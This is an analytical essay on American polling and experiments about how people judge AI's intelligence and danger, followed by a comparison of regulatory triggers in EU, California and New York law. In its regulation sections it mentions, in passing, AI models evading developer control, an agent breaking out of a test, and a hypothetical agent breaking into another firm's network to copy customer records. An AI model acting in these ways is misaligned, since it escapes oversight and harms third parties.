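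Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on polling with Bentley University, reports that Americans still rate AI as worse than people on every task included in both the 2023 and 2026 surveys. The share who rate it worse has fallen by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. Most people who changed their minds now consider AI about as good as a person, rather than better.

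People can be reluctant to rely on AI without doubting its abilities. eWeek's *Most Americans Now Say AI Will Do More Harm Than Good* describes a Quinnipiac poll that asked people to suppose an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, 81% wanted both the AI and a human, and 3% would rely on the AI alone. A pollster who asked only "Would you let an AI read your scan?" might wrongly conclude that these people think AI is incapable.

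### How worried people are, and what they want done

In June 2026, 52% of Americans felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 9% felt more excited than concerned. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) gives the figures for every year since 2021. Nearly all of the increase in concern came after the release of ChatGPT, when the share rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. It has stayed within two points of that level since, although AI systems have improved greatly.

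A larger Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026 found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% a positive one. Gallup found that 39% thought AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier but almost the same as in 2023.

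Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computing dean at Quinnipiac, said that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. Someone can easily have that second worry and still believe that AI has no intentions of its own, because such harm doesn't require the machine to act independently.

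Most people want more regulation. In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, and 68% said too little. The share was 80% among Democrats, 58% among Republicans and 63% among people who used AI heavily. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that the network's own poll from the same month showed Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

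The public supports regulating AI in principle but has little faith in the regulator. In Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence that the US government would regulate AI effectively. Some of this doubt reflects who is in power. Between 2024 and 2026, the share with little or no confidence rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans.

Broad questions also hide a lot of variation. When Annenberg asked about AI's effects in 13 areas over the next ten years, 57% of respondents expected a positive effect on medical research, but only 6% expected one on privacy and data security. Opinion on a specific issue can also shift without a clear change in general outlook. Between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, opposition to new data centers nearby rose from 49% to 61%, while the share expecting AI to be bad for the country fell from 42% to 39%,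 a change within the margin of error.

### Friends, tools and thieves

A study of metaphors suggests instead that Americans mostly see AI as both capable and friendly. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked people to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and give a reason. They collected 11,790 usable answers in 12 separate months between May 2023 and August 2024, from a sample that matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and education.

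The researchers grouped similar answers and found 20 common metaphors. The most frequent were a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). Only 57 people, or 0.5%, compared AI to a thief.

They then scored each answer for warmth and competence, which psychologists use to describe how people see one another. A language model turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For competence, the researchers averaged the embeddings of words associated with competence and subtracted the average for words associated with incompetence. An answer's score is the cosine of the angle between its embedding and the resulting direction, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (the same). All 20 metaphors had average competence scores above zero, and all but "thief" had average warmth scores above zero.

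This is evidence against the idea that Americans generally see AI as stupid and hostile. It also confirms that saying AI "looks things up" is a poor sign that someone thinks it is unintelligent, because the search engine was among the metaphors with the highest competence scores.

The scores are rough, however. One person wrote "Its a computer predicting the next word It has no understanding". The method correctly rated this clear denial of capability low on competence, but gave it a positive score for warmth. It also gave "It grinds my gears" a positive warmth score. Averaging thousands of answers removes random errors like these, but it would not remove a general bias in the method. For instance, ordinary descriptions of computers may use words that the method scores as competent even when the writer isn't impressed.

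The prompt also asked for a metaphor for how AI works, which gave people little reason to mention harm. During the same period, about half of Americans told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI. Many people evidently thought of AI as a helpful assistant and worried about it anyway, as someone might who likes a chatbot but fears what it will do to jobs or privacy.

Over the 16 months, the average warmth score rose by 41%, and the share of metaphors that made AI sound human rose by 34%. The competence score fell by 8%, even though the systems were improving. More people called AI a friend, a teacher or an assistant, and fewer called it a computer or a search engine. The data end in August 2024, before capable agents were in common use, so they can't show what people thought by late 2026.

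### Why two percentages do not give a joint belief

Suppose a share a of the public holds belief A, a share b holds belief B, and an unknown share x holds both. Everybody who holds both beliefs holds each of them, so x can't be larger than either a or b. To find the share who hold at least one belief, add a and b, then subtract x, because the sum counts the people who hold both twice. That share, a + b − x, can't be more than 1, so x must be at least a + b − 1. Since x also can't be negative,

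max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ x ≤ min(a, b).

Sixty-six percent believe that a chatbot looks up answers or follows a script, and 73% are concerned that AI threatens human survival. At least 39% (0.66 + 0.73 − 1) and at most 66% must therefore hold both views. If the two were unrelated, about 48% (0.66 × 0.73) would hold both.

The same two percentages are compatible with concerned people being either much less likely or much more likely than unconcerned people to believe in the database or the script. If 39% hold both the belief and the concern, then 53% of concerned people hold the belief, compared with everyone who is unconcerned. If 66% hold both, then 90% of concerned people hold the belief and no unconcerned people do.

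Even the range of 39% to 66% is too precise, because the two figures come from surveys of different people 13 months apart and lookup is a poor proxy for lack of intelligence. If the proxy is instead the belief that the AI guesses the next word (28%), the range is 1% to 28%. If it is the belief that one's assistant has no intentions (47% in Verasight's survey), the range is 20% to 47%. We can't tell from these numbers how many Americans hold the paired framing.

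Pollsters can avoid the problem by publishing how the same people answered both questions. In May and June 2026, The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters about extinction and about their political priorities. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Those figures alone show only that between 21% and 27% of voters thought extinction likely without ranking AI in their top two issues. The pollsters checked each person's answers and found that the figure was 25%.

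That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and also made AI a top issue. If the two answers were unrelated, the figure would be 0.27 × 0.06, or 1.6%. So voters who expected AI to wipe out humanity were hardly more likely than anyone else to treat AI as a political priority. "Don't care" overstates this, since a person can care a lot about a third issue.

Joint figures could also clarify what the American left believes about AI. If Kagan-Kans is right, much of the intellectual left sees language models as parrots. But YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that the share of liberals with that worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives stayed at about 45%. Many liberals may hold both beliefs, the parrot view may be common among writers but rare among voters, or people who once held it may have given it up.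 Separate percentages can't distinguish between these explanations.

Anyone could make a first attempt with the published Searchlight responses by counting how many of the people who chose each account of a chatbot also expressed a worry. Gallup asked its respondents both how AI compares with humans and whether it does more harm than good, so it could publish a better count of how many people hold each combination of views without running a new survey.

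### Questions that would measure the pairing

A survey to measure what the public believes would name the kind of system, ask about each ability separately, and then ask about particular harms. The table gives draft wording.

| Question | Answers | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Think of AI chatbots as they are today. Compared with a trained person, how well can they write a computer program? Give medical advice? | Much worse to much better; not sure | Performance |
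| If you asked a chatbot ten easy questions, how many would it answer correctly? | 0 to 10; not sure | Reliability |
| How much of what it writes does a chatbot understand? | None to all; not sure | Understanding, as the respondent defines it |
| Some AI programs can use other software. How many steps of a plan could one carry out before it needed a person's help? | None, a few, dozens, hundreds; not sure | Agency |
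| In the next 12 months, how likely is each of these to do serious harm in this country: false medical advice from chatbots; people becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots; AI programs breaking into computers without anybody telling them to? | Very unlikely to very likely; not sure | Harm alarm |
| What is the main reason you think AI could do harm? | It makes mistakes; people trust it too much; people will misuse it; it can act on its own; it will become more capable; some other reason; I don't think it could | How the person connects the two beliefs |

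These questions show whether someone's views that AI is unintelligent and that it is dangerous are consistent. For example, someone would contradict themselves by saying that AI programs cannot carry out a single step without help but will probably break into computers on their own this year. The last question identifies people who mean that AI is weak now but will be dangerous later.

An independent study gives some support for asking about abilities and policy separately. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed AI professionals and analyzed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They separate the debate over what an AI system is, from a passive tool to a human-like mind, from the debate over whether to speed up or slow down AI development.

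Some people tend to agree with any statement a pollster reads out, so asking them whether they agree that "AI is not intelligent" and then that "AI is dangerous" would overstate how many hold both views. Asking how well, how many or how likely avoids this. The pollster should put the harm questions first for a random half of the sample, because thinking about break-ins may change how capable AI seems. The questions should also specify a time. Our World in Data (2026) tracks a YouGov question on whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence, but somebody who answers yes may still think that today's systems are useless.

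Careless answers distort estimates of joint beliefs more than estimates of single ones. Suppose half the public believes only that AI is incapable and the other half believes only that it is dangerous. If people get one answer in ten wrong by accident, 9% of them (0.9 × 0.1) will seem to hold both beliefs. Opinions about AI are also unsteady. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, and their answers about AI's effect on the country had a correlation of only 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. Asking some respondents the same questions again a few weeks later would help a pollster estimate how much of the apparent overlap is noise.

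### Does human-like wording change opinion?

Even a perfect survey would not show where beliefs come from, so to find out whether wording changes opinion, researchers have to assign different texts to people at random. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with Americans who had no background in computer science.

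Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of news articles and company publications. The texts were about either large language models or recommendation systems, such as the software that picks videos on YouTube. The researchers edited each text into two versions. One used human-sounding verbs for what AI does. The other described people using AI as a tool, or used more mechanical verbs. For example, a sentence about what nobody fully understands ended with "how they think and make the decisions they do" in the human-like version, and "the mechanisms behind them" in the other. After removing people who did badly on a reading test, the researchers had 815 participants, including 97 who read a different text about AI's dangers.

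They analyzed the results with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data:

BF₁₀ = p(data | the wording has an effect) / p(data | it has no effect).

Its inverse, BF₀₁, measures the evidence for no effect. If BF₀₁ is 5, the data are five times as probable if the wording made no difference as if it made one. Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now favor "no effect" by 5 to 1, a probability of about 83%. Someone who had favored an effect by 10 to 1 should still favor it, but only by 2 to 1. Researchers usually regard a factor of less than 3 in either direction as weak or inconclusive evidence.

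Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can support the absence of an effect. A nonsignificant result may mean that there was no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. But to use a Bayes factor, researchers must say in advance how large an effect they would expect if there were one, because data can only count against a hypothesis that predicts something. Hou and colleagues repeated the analysis with smaller and larger expected effects and got generally similar results.

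They measured 13 opinions, including who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, and whether it is good for society. When they analyzed the two technologies together, the evidence favored no effect of human-like wording on 12 of the 13 and was inconclusive on whether AI would match human teachers. For language models alone, they found weak evidence of an effect on the teacher question, evidence of no effect on seven others, and inconclusive evidence on the remaining five.

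Participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for various mishaps, and the wording made no detectable difference to the rankings. This counts against the fear that human-like wording shifts blame from companies to programs, at least after a single reading. Hou and colleagues also cite an earlier paper, which Emily Bender co-wrote, in which human-like descriptions had no overall effect on people's trust in AI products. But people encounter such language every day for years, and neither study measured the effect of that.

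### What a text about danger did

The 97 people who read about AI's dangers afterwards had a worse view of AI's effect on society (BF₁₀ = 147,324) and less confidence that testing can make AI safe (BF₁₀ = 36.87). There was evidence of little or no change in how much responsibility they assigned to users and developers, or in their overall views on whether AI would replace people.

The result on society is more convincing than the one on safety testing, because participants answered the same question about society before and after reading. The questions on safety testing changed. One question before reading was whether testing can eliminate flaws, and one afterwards was whether it can prevent unexpected outcomes. If the later questions were more likely to get pessimistic answers, confidence would have fallen whatever people read.

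The questions on losing control show how much this can matter. Before reading, participants said whether they agreed that AI can influence people's opinions. Afterwards, they said whether they agreed with a much stronger claim, that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Average agreement fell in every group, by 0.14 points among people who had just read about catastrophic risk and by 0.29 to 0.75 points in the other four groups. The text on catastrophic risk may therefore have made people more worried about losing control, but the researchers tested only the change within that group and found the result inconclusive.

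Hou and colleagues also counted human-like phrases in participants' written descriptions of a conversation with a chatbot. They report "strong evidence" that people used more of these phrases after reading about dangers, but they give a Bayes factor of 2.671. Elsewhere they describe a factor of 2.893 as weak, so either 2.671 or "strong" is probably a mistake.

This experiment doesn't show that warnings of harm change opinions while claims about capability don't, because both versions of the ordinary texts made the same claims about what AI can do. Both versions of one article, for example, compared OpenAI's o1 model to PhD students on difficult tests, though their verbs differed. No participant read a text saying that AI was unintelligent. The danger text said that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons, which is both a warning and a very strong claim about capability, so either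 could have caused its effect.

### Describing an AI as autonomous or sentient

In four experiments reported in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) varied what 2,702 Americans read about Corion, an imaginary AI assistant that does calculations and searches for information. In some versions Corion was autonomous: it could turn itself on and choose its own goals. In others it was sentient and felt intense pleasure when a cool breeze came through the room. The comparison texts described Corion as lacking these capacities.

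The first experiment varied only autonomy and the second only sentience. The third and fourth varied both in a two-by-two design, so participants read about a Corion with both capacities, one or neither. Everyone then rated how harmful AI in general might be and how much they supported bans on advanced kinds of AI.

| Experiment | People | Autonomy: perceived harm | Autonomy: support for bans | Sentience: perceived harm | Sentience: support for bans |
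|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Raised | No clear effect | Not varied | Not varied |
| 2 | 256 | Not varied | Not varied | Raised | Raised |
| 3 | 741 | Raised | No clear effect | No clear effect | Lowered |
| 4 | 1,451 | Raised | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

In every experiment, describing Corion as autonomous made people see AI as more harmful. The effect was small, and it was smallest in the largest experiment, at about a tenth of a standard deviation. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who had read about an autonomous Corion would see AI as more harmful than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 53% of the time.

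Sentience had no consistent effect on support for bans. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that news coverage after ChatGPT's release, or their labels for the two capacities, may explain the reversal between the second and third experiments. Chance is a simpler explanation, since both results were only modestly significant and the largest experiment showed no effect.

The finding that autonomy raised perceived harm without raising support for bans also deserves some caution. People who saw more harm in AI tended to support bans more, with a correlation of 0.58 in the fourth experiment. If this relationship were entirely causal, an increase in perceived harm of a tenth of a standard deviation would raise support for bans by about 0.06 standard deviations. With 1,451 people, the researchers could reliably detect only effects of about 0.15 or more, so they could easily have missed the increase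 even if seeing more harm in AI does lead people to support bans.

The policies were also unusual. One question was about a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans", and another was about banning sentient AI. People who oppose such bans may be among the 86% who want independent safety standards, so the experiments provide little evidence about support for ordinary regulation.

They do offer a hint about Newton's fear of complacency. Telling people that an AI cannot act independently left them less worried about AI in general than telling them that it can. Because there was no neutral text, we can't tell whether the denial reassured people or the description of an autonomous AI alarmed them. Corion was also imaginary and did nothing dangerous. If anything, it was the victim in the story that followed, where its boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

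### An experiment on the paired framing

Neither group of researchers gave anyone a text that said AI was both unintelligent and dangerous. A two-by-two experiment could do so by varying the claim about capability and the emphasis on harm independently. Each participant would read one of four short articles about medical chatbots, identical except for passages like these:

| | Harm not stressed | Harm stressed |
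|---|---|---|
| **Capability affirmed** | "Chatbots can understand a question they have never seen before and work out an answer." | The same sentence, then: "When a chatbot gives false medical advice, people who follow it can be badly hurt." |
| **Capability denied** | "Chatbots only predict likely words. They do not understand the question or their own answer." | The same sentences, then the same warning. |

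The texts deny or affirm that AI understands, without changing what they say about its other abilities. Both versions are defensible because they use different meanings of "understand", which the researchers should explain to participants at the end. A fifth group would read about something unrelated to AI. Comparing the other groups with this one would show whether denying understanding reassures people or affirming it alarms them, which Pauketat and colleagues could not determine.

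Among people who read the warning, let D₁ be average concern after the denial minus average concern after the affirmation. Let D₀ be the same difference among people who did not read the warning. If Newton is right that skeptical writing makes readers complacent, both should be negative. If readers reason as Gary Marcus does, D₁ should be zero or positive, because a medical adviser that understands nothing is frightening. The interaction, D₁ − D₀, measures whether the warning raises concern more or less after the denial than after the affirmation.

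Repeating the experiment with a different harm would make it much more informative. A text that denies AI any ability and then warns that AI agents will break into computer networks undermines its own warning. If readers notice this, the denial should weaken the warning about break-ins more than the warning about medical advice. If it weakens both equally, readers are probably reacting to the general tone.

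The researchers should first measure whether participants accepted the claim about capability. They should then ask how concerned participants were, and whether they supported research into model goals and behavior and particular policies such as independent testing or slower development. They should also ask whether the article seemed to contradict itself and whether participants trusted the writer, because a paired framing might frighten people as intended and still make them trust the writer less.

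Such an experiment needs about 800 participants across its four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a main effect of 0.2 standard deviations, such as the average effect of denying capability. It needs about 3,100 to have the same chance of detecting an interaction of that size, because an interaction is the difference between two differences, each with its own sampling error. For an interaction of 0.1, it needs more than 12,000. Pauketat and colleagues faced this sample-size problem in their third experiment and roughly doubled the sample for the fourth.

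Opinions measured a minute after reading may not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in their persuasion experiments, much of the effect had faded. The researchers should therefore ask the main questions again after at least a month. They could also send some participants a new article with the same framing every week for three months, which would be closer to how people come across these claims.

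## Choosing what a regulation should depend on

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, and Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found that people in seven countries generally prefer rules that put safety ahead of innovation. A legislator who wants to act on this still has to choose a trigger, the fact that brings a system under the law. The trigger can be what the system is capable of, what people use it for, how its maker designed it, or what it does to people. Two legislators who are equally alarmed about AI may choose different triggers because they disagree about how intelligent it is.

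### Capability, or the computing power behind it

A capability trigger appeals to people who expect the worst harms to come from highly capable systems, such as models that could help build weapons or escape human control. Under the capability trigger in the EU's AI Act, makers of general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities" have extra duties to test the models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

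Measuring capability is difficult, so the act also uses computing power as a stand-in. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, regulators presume that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. For a typical language model, a common estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

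Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ operations, a fourteenth of the EU threshold. Training one with 500 billion parameters on 60 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²⁶, or 18 times the threshold.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish their methods for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties on developers of that size from January 2027.

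These laws can apply before anyone is hurt and whatever customers later do with the model. But they miss small models that do harm, such as a companion chatbot that encourages a delusion. Computation also becomes a less accurate stand-in for ability over time. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 10²⁵ in two years. The EU act's preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, calls for adjusting the threshold over time and supplementing it with capability benchmarks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

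A company whose model crosses the threshold may still argue that the model poses no systemic risk. Denying the model's capabilities can therefore help the company as well as its critics, because the company has fewer duties if its model is judged less capable.

Another gap concerns unreleased models. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, notes that the act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. An agent can break out of a test during that period. SB 53 partly covers this gap by also requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

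The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that 36 people worked in the unit that evaluates models. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred, where these had affected the EU, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. Uuk (2026) also summarized, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, an open letter complaining that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power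 and test results.

### Use

People who regard AI as a tool tend to prefer rules about use. On this view, a face-matching program is harmless when it sorts holiday photographs and dangerous when police use its matches to arrest people, whether or not the program is intelligent. Bender and Hanna, who think the word "AI" misleads people, could support a rule about use without settling what the word means.

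The AI Act's "high-risk" rules mostly work this way. One covers systems intended for the "recruitment or selection" of people, and requires measures such as risk management and human oversight. It would apply to both a crude scoring program and a leading language model. Nobody has to comply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the rules now start on December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

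California's legislature has passed a narrower bill regulating how AI is used, the No Robo Bosses Act. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, explain that it would stop employers from relying "solely" on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. An employer who relies on one "primarily" would need a person to corroborate the output. The bill was awaiting the governor's decision when they wrote in mid-September.

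A rule against relying "solely" on software can fail because a manager who approves every recommended dismissal after a ten-second look has formally taken part in the decision. Requiring corroboration helps only if the manager has the time, information and authority to disagree.

Use triggers also miss uses that legislators didn't think to list, and they work badly for agents. A company may buy an agent to repair software, which no high-risk list includes, and the agent may then enter another company's network. The law would have classified the agent by its assigned job, although the danger came from its other capabilities.

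### Product design

Weizenbaum's experience with ELIZA supports regulating design. If people become attached to a program that understands nothing, legislators can regulate the features that encourage attachment without basing the rules on the program's abilities. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, who want lawmakers to treat chatbots as products, would probably support this approach.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to chatbots that give human-like responses and can "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". Operators must tell users they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled, and must have a protocol for conversations about suicide. When they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. The law exempts bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service and productivity.

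New York went further in October 2026. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reported that the state had defined a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" and banned them in conversations with anyone under 18. From January 1, 2027, the attorney general can sue developers, and penalties could include damages, shutting down the chatbot and destroying data. In September, California required chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to independent audits. Oregon and Idaho enacted chatbot laws in the spring, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026).

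The EU has a simpler design rule. Since August 2, chatbots there have had to tell people that they are dealing with AI, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Companies that break the act's transparency rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

An inspector can check whether a notice is missing, or whether a chatbot guilt-trips users when they say goodbye, without proving that either made anybody ill. This is a big advantage because the evidence about severe harm from chatbots is thin. But legislators may pick the wrong feature to regulate. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, it made no clear difference whether people thought a person or a chatbot had written the flattery, so disclosure alone would probably not have protected them. A rule about flattery itself might have, but it would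 be harder to write and test.

### Effect on people

A rule triggered by effects lets legislators regulate AI without deciding what it is. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned manipulative techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behavior, if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

The words "or the effect" were added during the negotiations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis of the ban and the Commission's guidelines, the original proposal covered only subliminal techniques intended to change behavior. The final text added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and unintended changes in behavior. It still describes the techniques as "purposefully" manipulative, but under the guidelines a system can manipulate people without its provider intending harm. There is an exception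 if the result is incidental and the provider took appropriate precautions. A legislator who believes that AI has no intentions could therefore still vote for the ban.

*Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists the conditions that a case must meet. A provider must have put an AI system on the market, or someone must have used it. The system must use a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique that aims to materially distort behavior or does so in effect. Significant harm must follow or be likely to follow. The Commission's guidelines also require a plausible causal link between these steps.

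That test is demanding. One example of physical harm in the guidelines is a chatbot that promotes self-harm, and one example of exploiting the young is an AI toy that keeps children interested by encouraging increasingly risky challenges. An emotional appeal is acceptable if it is transparent and accurate. A language model's hallucinations are not a prohibited practice either, provided the company has warned users that they can happen.

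Regulators can consider how many people a system affects, but the effect on each person must still be significant. The ban would probably not cover the small average drop in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues measured after three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot, even if a hundred million people experienced it. It could cover the rare user whom a chatbot talks into self-harm, but someone would have to show that the chatbot's technique was a cause. An effect trigger most directly targets what people care about, but it is the hardest to enforce before harm occurs.

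Older laws against deception can work similarly. In October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults.

### Two systems under the four triggers

Suppose one company sells adults and teenagers a companion app built on the 8-billion-parameter model described above. Another sells businesses an agent that repairs their software and is built on the 500-billion-parameter model. Each company earns over $500 million a year and operates in California, New York and the EU.

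| Trigger | Companion app | Business agent |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | No. Its training is far below every threshold. | Yes, under the AI Act and SB 53, and under the RAISE Act from January 2027. |
| Use | No. Companionship is not on the EU's high-risk list. | Not while it repairs software. Yes from December 2027 if an EU client has it screen job applicants. |
| Design | Yes, under SB 243 and the EU's disclosure rule. New York's ban for minors follows in January 2027. | SB 243 exempts it as a business tool. The EU's disclosure rule applies if it deals directly with people. |
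| Effect | The EU ban applies if it manipulates users into decisions likely to cause significant harm. | The same ban could apply if it tricked an employee into revealing a password, but not if it simply exploited a software flaw. |

Regulating by capability alone would leave the companion app unregulated, while regulating by design alone would leave the agent almost unregulated. The companion app needs very little intelligence to fall under SB 243, so its maker would still owe users the notice and the suicide protocol even if it called the app a glorified autocomplete in court.

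Even a system that meets a trigger may do something the law doesn't require its developer to report. Suppose the agent breaks into another firm's network and copies customer records, without injuring anyone. As signed in 2025, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report incidents such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The theft might meet none of these definitions, in which case the developer would not have to report it under SB 53.

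### Will the state laws last?

Congress could preempt many of these state laws, which means overriding them with a federal law on the same subject. It has so far declined to do so, and in 2025 it rejected a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a court could strike one down. At the end of October 2026, Levy described Congress as doing little to regulate AI and state legislatures as full of new bills, despite Trump's warnings to the states.

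The trigger may affect which state laws survive. The same order asked for a proposed federal law that would preempt state AI laws but spare child-safety protections. If Congress enacted a similar law, New York's rules for companion chatbots could survive even if the RAISE Act were preempted. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, so the next federal proposal may be quite different.

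### Declaring that AI has no mind

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counted at least nine states that had enacted or introduced bills denying AI consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Idaho enacted one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House passed its bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, and bills were pending in five more states in June.

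Legal personhood is the ability to hold legal rights and duties. It doesn't require a mind, since corporations have it. A legislature can therefore deny personhood to AI without taking a position on whether AI is conscious, and Utah's law does roughly that. The Ohio and Missouri bills go further. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would "declare artificial intelligence systems nonsentient". Missouri's "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act", summarized in the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746*, would also deny that AI systems are self-aware and prevent them from being anyone's spouse.

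These bills deny that AI is conscious, but they don't deny that it is capable. Ohio's bill defines AI as software or machines "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", including learning and problem solving. The definition applies even to something people call superintelligence. The bill also imposes duties on developers, manufacturers and owners, according to Meeker (2025) in *Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement*, and is a clear and consistent example of paired framing in legislation.

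The sponsors also spoke about AI's status. Cody Maynard, the Oklahoma sponsor, argued that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would" and mentioned people trying to marry their AI companions, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. Thaddeus Claggett in Ohio reasoned that a talking donkey still wouldn't be human. Two scholars of citizenship, writing for News From The States, agreed about the donkey but objected to using the bill to decide the metaphysical question of whether beings of metal and silicon can have feelings.

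The Regulatory Review's essayist argues that such laws are premature and close the question permanently. "Permanently" is too strong, since a legislature can repeal its own statutes, but none of these laws requires anyone to review the evidence again.

The declaration changes little for most regulation, because it doesn't bring any system under a safety rule or exempt one. Its practical use is to stop people from blaming the machine. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that Kentucky legislator Adrielle Camuel proposed in September 2026 both that AI cannot be a person and that it cannot be a shield from criminal liability.

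### Has the paired framing influenced lawmakers?

The non-sentience bills show that legislators have used the version of the framing in which AI has no mind and people must answer for its harms. There is much less evidence that they have relied on the version in which AI performs badly and is dangerous.

*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analyzes reports from AI committees in 18 US states, which show what legislators and officials discussed before writing laws. It records every risk that each report mentions and compares the results with a database of 65 documents that classify AI risks.

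| Risk | Share of the literature | Share of state reports |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 61% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 40% | 44% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 56% | 22% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |

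Unreliable software appears in 22% of these reports, a share that would probably be higher if skeptics such as Marcus and Karpf had shaped them. Instead, the committees described AI as transformative and unavoidable. Illinois compared generative AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and Massachusetts drew a parallel with the space race. Across nine sectors, from health to farming, the reports covered AI's benefits more than its risks.

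The reports contain little capability denial, and other explanations for the 0% in the last row fit at least as well as the theory that legislators didn't worry about AI's goals because they thought it was a mere tool. Most of the reports date from 2023 or 2024, before capable agents were in common use. Committees often had instructions to study jobs or government services. Industry was also well represented. Of the 35 outside participants who informed New Jersey's committee, 19 came from companies and 11 from universities. The comparison is also a little unfair to the committees, because the database consists of documents written to catalog AI's risks.

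The omission also did not prevent California from legislating later. The state's committee reported in 2023, and two years later California enacted SB 53, which refers to models that evade control.

The sponsors of California's two 2025 laws explained the laws without belittling AI. Senator Steve Padilla, who sponsored SB 243, called AI a potentially powerful tool for education and research, and blamed companies' incentive to capture young people's attention. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called AI transformative.

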